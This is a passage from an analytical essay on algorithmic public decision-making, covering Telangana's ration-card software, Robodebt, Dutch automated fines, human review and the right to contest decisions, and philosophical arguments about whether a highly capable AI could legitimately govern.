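Telangana is also where software's role in deciding who gets food has been most disputed. Ration cards there entitle poor families to cheap grain. To qualify, a family must have an income below 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in towns, and it can't own a car or have a member in a regular job. Officials used to check this by visiting families. In 2016 the state began using Samagra Vedika, which combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident.

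Spellings of names and addresses vary between the databases, so the system has to estimate which records belong to the same person, using a technique called entity resolution. According to Amnesty International (2024), the software first discards pairs of records that clearly don't match, then scores the remaining pairs for similarity, and finally groups the records that probably refer to one person. If someone's group includes a record of a car, the system marks the family as ineligible.

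The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation carried out with Al Jazeera, describes how this affected Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living. The system confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. The family lost the right to buy up to 12 kg of rice at one rupee a kilo, when the market price was about 40 rupees. Bee tracked down the car's real owner, and officials admitted the mistake. They still refused her a card, saying her family earned too much, which the investigation found was untrue.

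Formally, the system only assisted officials, who could overrule it if they gave reasons and evidence. But they often sided with it even when there was proof against it, so in many cases it effectively made the decision.

### Two ways to get a list wrong

Leaving out a family that should be on the list is wrongful exclusion. Putting on a family that shouldn't be there is wrongful inclusion. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), which tests such lists in Indonesia, measures them as follows:

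$$\text{exclusion error} = \frac{\text{poor households left out}}{\text{all poor households}} \qquad \text{inclusion error} = \frac{\text{non-poor households on the list}}{\text{all households on the list}}$$

Reducing one error often raises the other, because a list-maker who can't tell perfectly who is poor has to choose a cutoff. *AllotNet* (2026) gives an example from survey data collected in Kismayo, a Somali port. A program ranked households by a score, and 373 of them counted as short of food on one standard measure. The table compares a short list with a longer one, using household counts calculated from the published error rates.

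| | Short list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Households on the list | about 173 | 373 |
| Households short of food, on the list | 141 | 244 |
| Households short of food, left out | 232 | 129 |
| Other households on the list | 32 | 129 |
| Exclusion error | 62% | 35% |
| Inclusion error | 19% | 35% |

The longer list adds 103 households that are short of food and 97 that aren't. If the amount of food stays the same, each household's ration falls by more than half. Whether the longer list is better depends on how bad it is to miss a hungry family compared with feeding one that could manage. A more accurate score could reduce both errors, but some trade-off would remain as long as the score made mistakes.

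The errors also depend on who counts as poor. By another measure, based on what people had recently eaten, 641 households in Kismayo were short of food. Against that measure, the same short list has an exclusion error of 75% and an inclusion error of only 6%.

In Telangana, who keeps a card depends on how strictly the software matches names. Loose matching catches more car owners whose names appear under different spellings, but also more people like Syed Ali. Exact matching would protect him but let many car owners keep their cards. David Nolan of Amnesty International told the investigators that governments have a reason to prefer loose matching, because they have to justify the cost of the system by finding enough fraud. The state's IT secretary, Jayesh Ranjan, dismissed such concerns as misgivings and said that checks had found very high accuracy.

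### How many families lost their cards wrongly?

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards from 2014 to 2019. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of these cancellations, since it didn't exist for the first two years, and some of the cards must have belonged to people who had died, moved or never qualified.

The best evidence comes from *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), the activist S. Q. Masood's case before the Supreme Court of India. On 27 April 2022, two judges directed the state to make a field check of every card it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016, about 1.9 million cards. The order doesn't mention an algorithm, though Masood's lawyer blamed a computer, according to The News Minute. The judges told the state that it couldn't cancel cards before verifying them, as Chowdhury (2022) reported in *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'*.

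Families sent in 491,899 applications for a fresh check. By July 2022 officials had dealt with 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The share of wrongful rejections among all 1.9 million cancelled cards could be lower, because people who knew they didn't qualify had less reason to apply. It could also be higher, if officials again relied on the software and turned down eligible families, as they did with Bee. The Pulitzer Center investigation therefore goes too far in concluding that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. The approvals come to only 0.8% of the cancelled cards, but 15,471 is still a lot of families to leave without cheap rice, even if a few of them had become poor after the cancellation.

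Nobody outside the government can easily improve on these figures. The state refused to release the source code, saying that Posidex, the company behind the software, had rights over it. Amnesty International had to abandon its audit because it couldn't access the software.

### Bribes and blind spots

Ranjan's main defence of the system was that the old one relied on officials' discretion, which was opaque and led to corruption. He has a point. A fixed rule can't be bribed, and it applies the same test to every family, including that of the village headman's brother, while an official's decision might depend on his mood or the family's caste. But this advantage is real only if the rule gets the facts right, and an official who visited Bee's three-room house, where 13 people live, would have seen that there was no car.

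Telangana has since tried both approaches. In November 2023 its High Court said that Maher Bee, another woman whose family the system had wrongly listed as owning a car, was eligible for a card whenever the state issued new ones. When the state invited applications two months later, it was still using the same technology, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). For a later round, it announced home visits to check applicants' details, as The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* reports. By July 2025 the programme was to cover 85% of the population, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana*. Covering so many people should reduce wrongful exclusion, but it also means giving cheap or free rice to more families who don't need it.

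Complaints about wrongful inclusion followed. ETV Bharat's *నెలలుగా రేషన్ తీసుకోవట్లేదా?* (2026) reports allegations that officials in some areas had taken up to 2,000 rupees a card and that nobody had made the field checks on many applications. If the allegations are true, they support Ranjan's case against discretion and show that promising home visits doesn't prevent wrongful inclusion unless officials make them.

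The state is now looking for cards to cancel again. In the old Karimnagar district, officials suspect that more than 50,000 of 1.1 million cards are bogus, according to ETV Bharat's *రేషన్కార్డుదారులకు షాకింగ్ న్యూస్!* (2026). This time they have sent the suspect names to the ration shop dealers, who must say which families qualify, and they promise to remove people only after a check finds them ineligible. Dealers know things about their customers that no database records, so they might well have spotted the mistake about Syed Ali, but they would also be well placed to ask a family for money to stay on the list.

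## What is gained and lost when human judgement is removed

The dispute over Telangana's ration cards was partly about whether officials or software make worse mistakes. The two tend to make different kinds of mistake. Bias here means error in one direction, as when an office fines every driver too much, whether or not prejudice is involved. Noise is variation between decisions on similar cases, as when two officers give different fines to drivers who did the same thing.

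### Bias and noise

Suppose the right fine for a speeding offence is €100. One officer charges €60, another €100 and another €140, and it is a matter of luck which of them a driver meets. The average is right, so the officers have no bias, but they have plenty of noise. A program that charges everyone €120 has no noise and a bias of €20. Statisticians often compare such cases by squaring each error and taking the average, which gives

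$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

where noise is the standard deviation of the decisions. The officers score about 1,067 and the program 400. By this measure the program is better, even though it overcharges every single driver. It stops being better once the overcharge passes about €33.

A fixed program removes noise because the same facts always produce the same result. This benefits people who would otherwise get a harsher decision just because their case went to a strict officer. A language model may not remove noise, since it can answer the same question differently on another attempt.

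The formula does not, however, account for how errors add up for one person. A driver fined by a different officer each time will sometimes pay too much and sometimes too little, whereas a program that sets fines too high will overcharge her, and everyone else in the country, every time. No neighbouring office will have different results that might make someone suspicious. But an engineer who finds the mistake can correct it everywhere in an afternoon, which no police chief could do with thousands of officers.

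Officials can be biased as well as noisy. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials awarding student grants sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. On one occasion the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Software that doesn't see students arrive can't judge them that way. But if its designers had written the sewing rule into the program, every girl who applied would have received less.

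### A driver on the way to hospital

A mother is driving at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone because her son is having a severe allergic reaction. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped her could ask why she was speeding and let her go with a warning. If the officer wrote a ticket and she didn't pay, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case before it went to a judge.

According to Bovens and Zouridis, cameras have since recorded most speeding, and a central agency has sent out fines that depend only on the speed. The driver can appeal to a prosecutor, who is the first person to look at the case. Prosecutors could once reduce a fine if a road sign had been missing, but the new law removed that power.

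The camera doesn't pull the mother over, which is one advantage for her, but it also can't escort her to the hospital.

Parliament could add an exemption for medical emergencies, but somebody would have to define an emergency. A taxi driver with a passenger in labour would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a father who mistook a fever for meningitis would, or a farmer taking a vet to a calving cow. Officials have discretion partly because no list of exceptions is ever complete.

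A capable AI could handle many of these cases. The mother could send a language model a message and the hospital's admission record, and it could compare them with the purpose of the law. It would need a way to receive facts that its designers had not thought to ask for, and the authority to act on them. The Dutch fines system had neither, but that was a choice about its design and mandate, and it doesn't show that only humans can deal with unforeseen cases.

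Mercy is harder to automate than an exception. An exception means that the mother did nothing wrong, while mercy forgives a penalty she deserves. If an ambulance would have reached her son sooner but she panicked, an officer might still tear up the ticket because she has had a bad enough night. An AI could also waive the fine, but if it did so for everyone who sent a similar message, that would soon become a rule, and other drivers would learn what to write. Some people would add that mercy has to come from someone who knows what it is like to fear for a child. Better predictions can't settle whether they are right, because their claim is about what mercy is.

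Human mercy is also a large source of inconsistency. Whether a Dutch driver got a ticket depended on the impression he made on the officer, so a charming driver presumably did better than a sullen one with the same excuse.

The mother may also want a reason. A fixed table gives a clear one, that driving 20 km/h over the limit costs a set amount, but it doesn't address what she said about her son. A language model could write her a considerate letter that does, but the letter may not describe what produced the decision. An official's letter may not either, because people are often wrong or insincere about their own motives. An official can, however, answer a court's follow-up questions and lose her job for lying.

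Finally, officials can refuse to carry out unjust orders, though they can also ignore just ones. If a government ordered fines for anyone who drove to a hospital that was treating wounded protesters, some officers would quietly write no tickets, while traffic cameras would keep recording number plates. Refusals like these officers' have at times held rulers back. Developers could train an AI to refuse unjust orders, but whoever controlled its training could also remove the refusal from every copy at once.

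### Discretion moves to the designers

Bovens and Zouridis argue that in large government offices, computers moved discretion from the officials who deal with the public to the people who design the systems.

At the student grants office, computers took over decisions gradually. In the mid-1960s they only stored records and printed letters. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in students' forms and the computer decided without them. By the early 2000s students entered the data themselves, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call the office of the 1960s a street-level bureaucracy, that of the early 1980s a screen-level one and that of the early 2000s a system-level one.

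Somebody still had to turn the law into a program, and that meant choosing definitions for its vague terms. The designers of the student finance system chose one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and a court later rejected it. A designer's misreading of a rule affects every case in which the software applies it, not just the files handled by one clerk.

For this reason Bovens and Zouridis regard building such a system as a form of legislation. They want parliament to review the software before it comes into use, and the agency to publish its decision trees online so citizens can check them. They also propose hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the rule when the result is plainly unjust. A hardship clause would help the mother if she knew about it and had the energy to write in.

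Their systems consisted of if/then rules that a patient lawyer could read. A program that has learned from data, like the one that controls the signs on Interstate 24, has no line of code in which a designer defined "emergency". Its designers instead exercise their discretion when they choose the training data and the reward, where it is harder for a parliament to see.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when the designers get it wrong. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office's figures were yearly. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the scheme divided a person's yearly income by 26 and used the result as an estimate of her fortnightly earnings. If this was more than she had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

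For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and spend the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The system averages her A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, so someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$50. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights and bills her A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

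The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year. It gives biased results for anyone who moves in and out of work, because it spreads their wages over weeks when they weren't earning them. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes one person who, much like the woman in the example, had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. Pay also varied from one pay period to the next for around 53% of Australian casual workers in 2014.

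Robodebt had no noise, since identical records produced identical debts. A check for discrimination between groups might have missed the problem, because the arithmetic was wrong for anybody with an uneven income. This fits Narayanan's (2026) argument in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that discrimination is too narrow a way to understand the harm automated decisions do, and that one has to look at the organisations that use them.

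The main human check the government dropped was an official's inquiry into the individual case. Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate, for instance by asking the employer for payslips. Under the scheme, the mismatch was enough to raise a debt, and the recipient had to disprove it. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so recipients could have to find payslips that were several years old.

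Legal advice could have stopped the scheme before it began. In November 2014, lawyers told the Department of Social Services that averaging income in this way did not comply with the legislation, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. A later royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, found no evidence that anyone passed the advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. Tribunals ruled against averaging in numerous appeals by recipients, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the government kept using the formula for everyone else.

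The correction therefore took five years from the first legal warning. The scheme continued for almost three years after the end of 2016, when it was already under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

By then 526,000 people had received debt notices. The government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had taken more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), some of whom borrowed or used up their pension savings to pay. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the royal commission found the scheme had caused at least three suicides.

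The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion after a second settlement. Roughly A$1 billion of this must be demands the government cancelled before anyone had paid them. Even so, the scheme, which was meant to raise A$1.7 billion, cost the state money.

Removing human judgement was only part of the cause. People chose the formula and kept it after the warnings. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote in the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that it was remarkable how little interest there had been in ensuring that the scheme was lawful. Clerks ordered to divide by 26 would have produced the same false debts, though more slowly. But a clerk who had to ring the woman's employer would have discovered within minutes that she had lost her job in December.

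Robodebt is weak evidence about what a capable AI would do, because it relied on simple arithmetic, dividing annual income by 26, and a good language model could probably have explained the flaw. It shows more strongly that a government can know about a bias in its software and leave it there, so the claim that an engineer can fix a program in an afternoon is true only if somebody in charge wants it fixed.

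Working out who was responsible has taken longer still. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which heard 39 witnesses in private for its reinvestigation and produced a 445-page report. An opinion column in Independent Australia, *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, objects that the public never heard those witnesses.

### When removing bias seems unfair

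People affected by a decision may consider it less fair when an algorithm makes it, even if the algorithm has no favourites. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), Newman, Fast and Harmon told 199 working adults that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff, and that either its managers or an algorithm had chosen which employees. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of the managers' decisions at 4.92 and the algorithm's at 4.21.

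The reason seems to be what people think a machine leaves out. Participants believed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did and was just as good at judging things that can be counted, such as hours worked, but that it took much less account of leadership, attitude and potential.

The penalty was far smaller among people who had a personal stake. The researchers described a possible new system for pay and promotions to 1,654 employees of a large university. An algorithm scored 3.35 for fairness, only slightly below a human team's 3.52. Judging staff on countable things instead of personal qualities lowered the fairness score more (3.30 against 3.58), whether a human or an algorithm did the judging. These employees most disliked having their work reduced to numbers, which a human office can also do.

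In another of the experiments, the algorithm also assessed videos in which employees explained their year and put their results in context. Students still rated it less fair than a manager who used the same material (3.87 versus 4.35). They were judging a hypothetical algorithm before ChatGPT was released, and people who are now used to explaining themselves to a chatbot might answer differently.

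Some people see the human official as the problem. In *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, Miller and Keiser (2021) gave 394 Americans an invented news story about a junction where drivers kept running the red light. The city could post police officers there or install a camera. Half the participants saw a photograph of two Black officers with the story, and half saw one of two white officers.

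Among Black respondents, 43% preferred the camera when the officers in the photograph were Black and 59% when they were white, according to a summary of the study, Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*. Black respondents who saw white officers were also more than twice as likely to name the risk of a search among their two main concerns about fairness (36% against 16%). The officers' race made no significant difference to white respondents. The reasoning behind the effect is easy to follow, since a camera can't search anyone's car, but its true size is uncertain because only 116 participants were Black.

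These results are compatible, since whether people find it fair to remove human judgement seems to depend on whose judgement they would otherwise face. An employee with a decent manager loses someone who might understand her, but a driver who expects hostility from the police avoids it and gives up nothing else. The camera lost much of its appeal when the officers in the photograph were Black, so automation isn't the only remedy for the driver.

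The 2025 experiment by Wuttke and colleagues suggests that people also care about being able to challenge a decision. If a system has the wrong facts about someone and she can't challenge its decision, its impartiality is of little use to her.

### Keeping a human in the process

The obvious compromise, in which a machine proposes and a human approves, is prone to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Telangana's officials are an example. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research from 2000 in which expert systems greatly improved the legal quality of decisions when they covered the whole case. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of the case, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that partial automation may therefore be worse than either full automation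 or none.

Officials also have an incentive to follow the system, because they can blame the computer if its decision is wrong, but have to explain themselves if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong.

Nevada planned to have generative AI draft its rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts, with a human referee signing or revising each draft. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee might then get through 96 cases in an eight-hour day instead of two or three. Five minutes is enough to read the draft but hardly enough to check it against the transcript for omissions. The department would also investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the draft, which is a sensible way to find faults in the software but makes signing easier than revising.

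Even a diligent reviewer may help less than expected. Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of these mistakes but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions leaves 25 errors and adds 19, for a total of 44. A reviewer who approves almost everything, catching just five mistakes and adding none, leaves 45. Review helps a lot only when the human knows something the system doesn't, as the mother's doctor would.

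A token human role doesn't make people feel better about the process either. Newman and colleagues compared four ways of setting bonuses. Participants saw the two led by an algorithm as less fair than the two led by people, even though one of the algorithm-led methods let staff adjust the figures by up to 10%. They were more comfortable when humans decided first and could then consult an algorithm. People seem to distinguish between getting help from an algorithm and delegating the decision to it, even when the software and staff are the same.

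### Is there a right to a human decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, for example where a national law authorises the automated decision and includes safeguards. Under some of the exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in.

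The right covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so it does little for the claimant if a referee's five-minute signature counts as a human decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review afterwards.

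The legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks a general right to a human decision is a mistake. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose the design and the training data. The right really demands a human at the last moment. He considers possible justifications for it, including accuracy, the chance to take part, and the need for reasons and individual treatment, and finds that none of them supports a general right.

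To show that human judgement can be less accurate, he cites Flint, Michigan, where residents pressured the city into giving up a very effective program for finding defective water pipes. The people who made the choices instead found far fewer. He also argues that other people's reasons are as hidden from us as any program's, and that engineers can often make a program easier to examine if they choose to.

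Huq also doubts that a human decision is more respectful. *A Right to a Better Decision*, an admiring essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, quotes his observation that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger air your flaws and perhaps come to dislike you. The Black respondents who preferred a camera to white police officers would probably agree. Huq concludes that if a machine makes mistakes, people are owed a better machine, and he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

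This is persuasive against a right that would apply to every decision, since nobody needs an official to approve each change of the signs on Interstate 24. It is less persuasive for the mother, because calibration, in its usual statistical sense, concerns groups. If a system gives 1,000 drivers a 10% chance of having had a real emergency, and 100 of them did have one, it is well calibrated whichever 100 they were. She needs someone, or something, to look at her evidence. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality, but then her case depends largely on due process, which again raises the question of who should hear it. According to Coglianese, Huq accepts that machines may do worse than humans at choices about fundamental values.

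Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that people's bad decisions don't show that machines will do better, especially when the decision is about a person and involves emotional and moral considerations. This is a fair reminder that those who favour machines have to show that machines decide better, but it doesn't settle whether they do in any particular case. For example, traffic cameras may well treat drivers more fairly than the police in one city but less fairly than the police in another.

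A narrower right, to challenge an AI's decision, seems more useful. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes a procedure for this modelled on due process. The cameras could then keep fining the great majority of drivers, who have no excuse, and the mother could contest her fine by sending in her son's hospital record. Whoever reads it must have the power to cancel the fine, which the Dutch prosecutors lacked in the case of the missing sign. The people who can change the rule must also be told about successful challenges. Australia's tribunals could cancel one person's false debt, but the formula kept producing false debts for others.

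## Whether better decisions would give an AI the right to rule

Robodebt's formula was wrong, which makes it easy to say that the scheme should never have had so much power. An AI that hardly ever made mistakes would be a harder case. Someone who wanted it to govern could argue like this:

1. Government should serve people's interests.
2. An AI would serve those interests better than elected or appointed people do.
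3. Whoever decides better should decide.

Anyone who accepts all three claims has to accept that the AI should decide. Opinion polls can't settle the argument, because it is about legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions. Most participants in the Global Dialogues would never let an AI make the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. But they could be mistaken, as people were when they believed that God had chosen their king.

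### People's interests, and who serves them better

Almost everyone accepts that government should serve people's interests, but it matters whether those interests include having a say in the rules they live under. If they cover only things like health, safety and income, a government that made everyone richer and banned all criticism would be doing its job perfectly. If having a say also counts, an AI ruler starts at a disadvantage because it takes that say away from everyone. It would have to do enough good in other ways to make up for the loss, and someone would have to judge how much was enough.

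The claim that an AI would do better is most plausible for predictions. But predictions don't settle how to weigh an injury against an hour of driving. Some philosophers think even this question has a correct answer. If so, a very capable AI might know it better than people do, but nobody could check its answer against hospital records, as they could with a forecast of injuries.

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of "guardians" could have the knowledge and virtue to rule everyone else. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that an AI far more capable than any human might seem to have the knowledge. It also discusses Hélène Landemore's argument that diverse groups of people who deliberate together decide better than individual experts. It is an open question whether such groups would also decide better than a mind quite unlike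 a human one. An argument for democracy based only on its results could therefore fail if AI became good enough at making decisions.

### The magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, makes a careful case for letting an AI form policy. In his thought experiment, a society finds a box of unknown origin and must decide whether to use it. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests, it reaches the goals much better than human experts do, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reasons, even afterwards.

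He thinks politics has to begin by settling a society's fundamental values. The society should then adopt whichever policies fit those values best, and he assumes that in some complex areas an AI will be better than people at finding them. The defence is "shallow" because he builds it on that assumption and then tests it against only five objections:

- People need to take part in politics to live well. Sætra replies that Aristotle, the usual authority for this view, can also be read as ranking the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that few people take much part today.
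- People won't regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. He replies that they would still take part in debates about values, which are easier to follow than debates about policy.
- Machines can't be moral, so they shouldn't make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. He replies that this would rule out even the brake assistance in cars.
- Nobody can follow the AI's reasoning. He replies that politicians already rely on economists whose methods they don't understand, and judge the advice by its results.
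- Nobody would answer for the decisions. He suggests holding the AI's makers legally responsible, or appointing a human council to supervise it.

Most of these replies compare the AI with existing governments instead of an ideal one. If an AI government were no worse than the present one in these five respects and produced better policies, Sætra would call it an improvement. That is a reasonable standard, but the point about participation is weaker than it looks, because someone who has never been to a council meeting may still care a great deal about being able to vote the council out.

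The comparison also depends on what Sætra leaves to people. They would choose society's goals democratically, and they would still be able to supervise the AI and scale back its use. On the school road, they would decide how much an injury counts, and the AI would find the limits that follow. Because the AI would be acting on a mandate from people, even this sympathetic defence stops short of an AI ruler, except in one case. If the box really had a mystical origin, Sætra thinks no particular group would have reason to object to its rule. Real AI comes from companies that mostly want to make a profit, so he insists on strong supervision.

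Sætra's division of labour is also harder to maintain than it sounds. The mandate to halve serious injuries while barely lengthening journeys might allow two plans, one that mainly protects children on foot and one that mainly protects motorcyclists. Parents and motorcyclists would hardly see the choice between them as purely technical, even though both plans meet the goal. Sætra accepts that technical questions are political too. A parliament could add an instruction about children, but only if it noticed the problem.

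In a later lecture, which the University of Oslo summarises on its website, Sætra argued that if human involvement in politics matters to us, we may need new and stronger defences of it.

### Knowing better and being in charge

The American philosopher David Estlund offers one such defence in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He denies that people should decide simply because they decide better, and calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy. An accountant may manage money far better than her neighbour, but she has no right to take over his bank account. If she did so and doubled his savings, he could be glad of the money and still say, correctly, that she had no right to do it.

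Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but he argues that authority over other people needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. "Qualified" here means roughly "reasonable", so a racist can't veto a law against discrimination, but a person doesn't need expertise to count. A reasonable mother could agree that an AI predicts crashes superbly and still reject how it weighs her child's safety against other people's time. If she can reasonably reject its authority over that question, the AI has no right to settle it for her, even if its answer is right.

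This requirement seems to rule out majority rule too, because some reasonable people reject it. Estlund answers that equal votes don't place anyone's judgement above anyone else's, so they need less justification than an arrangement that does. It is harder to decide which views count as qualified. If nearly everyone's views count, hardly any government will meet the requirement, but an AI ruler might meet it easily if the views of people who distrust machines are excluded.

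The accountant's skill doesn't give her authority over her neighbour's money, whether or not one accepts the requirement. A defender of AI rule therefore has to identify something besides skill that would give an AI authority over everyone.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view of authority suggests that better decisions might give an AI the right to rule. He held that an authority is legitimate when people who follow its directions do better at what they already have reason to do. For example, drivers already have reason not to hit anyone. If they hit fewer people by obeying the speed limit at a foggy bend than by trusting their own eyes, the limit has authority over them, whether or not they know how anyone chose it. But as Rost explains, Raz's view requires that people can judge the authority's record for themselves.

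That is feasible while the AI does a limited job. If it set the limits in half a country's towns and councils set them in the other half, anyone could compare the injuries. If the AI ruled the whole country, there would be no council-run towns to compare. Injuries might fall from six a year to two, but people would need to know how many there would have been under a council, and the AI would also have changed the country's jobs, housing and traffic. Rost adds that an AI far more capable than its subjects could anticipate and influence the figures they judge it by. It might even be the only one able to tell whether those figures still measured what people care about. Raz's view could therefore justify a good deal of delegation, but it gives less support the more power the AI has.

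### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Estlund was writing about human experts, and Danaher develops a similar argument about computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He is concerned with ordinary offices that rely more and more on algorithms, until people can neither follow the decisions nor influence them. He sets aside the case of machines that seize power.

Much of the criticism of such systems is that they are hidden, meaning that they collect and use people's data without their knowledge or consent. Danaher thinks it is at least as serious that they can be opaque, meaning that people can't understand how they reach their decisions. Suppose a ministry secretly tracks drivers' phones to set speed limits. Its process is hidden, and the main wrong is the invasion of privacy. If the ministry instead asks the drivers' permission and publishes all its data and code, but nobody can follow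 how the code arrives at a limit of 40 km/h, the process is still opaque, and people have lost their part in the decision.

He argues that legitimate public decisions require a procedure that people can take part in and understand, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

Danaher argues that good results alone don't make a procedure legitimate. A court that treated witnesses cruelly would be illegitimate even if the cruelty led to more accurate verdicts. He thinks results matter too, because a respectful procedure that kept producing terrible decisions would also be defective. The cruel court doesn't show that people must *understand* a procedure, so he defends that requirement by appealing to their equal moral standing. A tax office must say more than "our system picks out likely evaders". Taxpayers must be able to examine and dispute the factors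 the system uses, though not every line of code.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse to illustrate where this could lead. An algorithm puts each item on whatever shelf has room, so very different products end up side by side. The system is efficient and the workers know what it is for, but they can't find anything without the computer. He fears that government could become like this through a series of sensible purchases.

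He gives three reasons why it would be hard to build only systems that people can understand. Companies and governments keep code secret, programs that learn from data develop rules that nobody wrote, and each new program interacts with many others. Legislators could limit secrecy. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime, if they received warnings about its limits. Rost points out that COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and that people couldn't examine it because its developer claimed a trade secret. Programs that learn are harder to deal with. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, distinguishes opacity that people can overcome by learning to read code from opacity that may be permanent.

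### Why Danaher rejects both resistance and accommodation

One response would be to get rid of such systems. Danaher doubts that this is practical, since the technology is everywhere and people often don't notice it. More importantly, he doubts that it is right, because programs that catch tax evaders help to pay for public services, and a carefully designed program might treat minorities more fairly than a prejudiced official would. Chomanski also thinks governments have good reasons to rely on algorithms despite the threat to legitimacy.

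The alternative is to keep the systems and find a way for people to continue taking part. Danaher examines several proposals and thinks none is enough by itself.

| Proposal | How it might help | Danaher's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Have humans review the systems and overrule them | Somebody could catch bad decisions | Reviewers may not understand the system, and if they do, everyone else has to trust these experts |
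| Improve people's minds with drugs or implants | More people could follow complex reasoning | Modest improvements wouldn't let anyone follow calculations on billions of pieces of data |
| Let citizens record what officials do | People could prove how an office treated them | A recording doesn't explain a calculation |
| Give everyone a personal AI | It could explain the other systems | Somebody else has to build it, and people may simply defer to it |
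| Merge human minds with computers | People could think as the systems do | This is speculative, and there might be no separate individuals left to take part |

He allows that two of these might work together. The law could restrict governments to systems that the ablest humans can understand, and enhancement could bring everyone else up to that level. He isn't hopeful that the enhancements will arrive in time.

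The personal AI seemed further off in 2016 than it does now, when anyone can ask a chatbot to explain a letter from the tax office. This helps people who used to depend on an expert. But the chatbot is opaque and belongs to a company, so they now have to trust the chatbot and its owner instead of the expert.

Danaher may also be asking for the wrong kind of understanding. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), argues that governments should justify a system as a whole, in terms the public can understand and by standards that people have set politically. For speed limits, a government would have to defend the weight it gives to injuries and show who gains from the resulting limits and who bears the risk. Citizens could debate this without understanding the program's calculations. If Pamuk is right, an opaque program can work within a legitimate mandate, and the threat of algocracy is easier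 to accommodate than Danaher thinks. Her argument doesn't support an AI ruler, though, because the AI itself would set the standards.

### Does a machine owe anyone an explanation?

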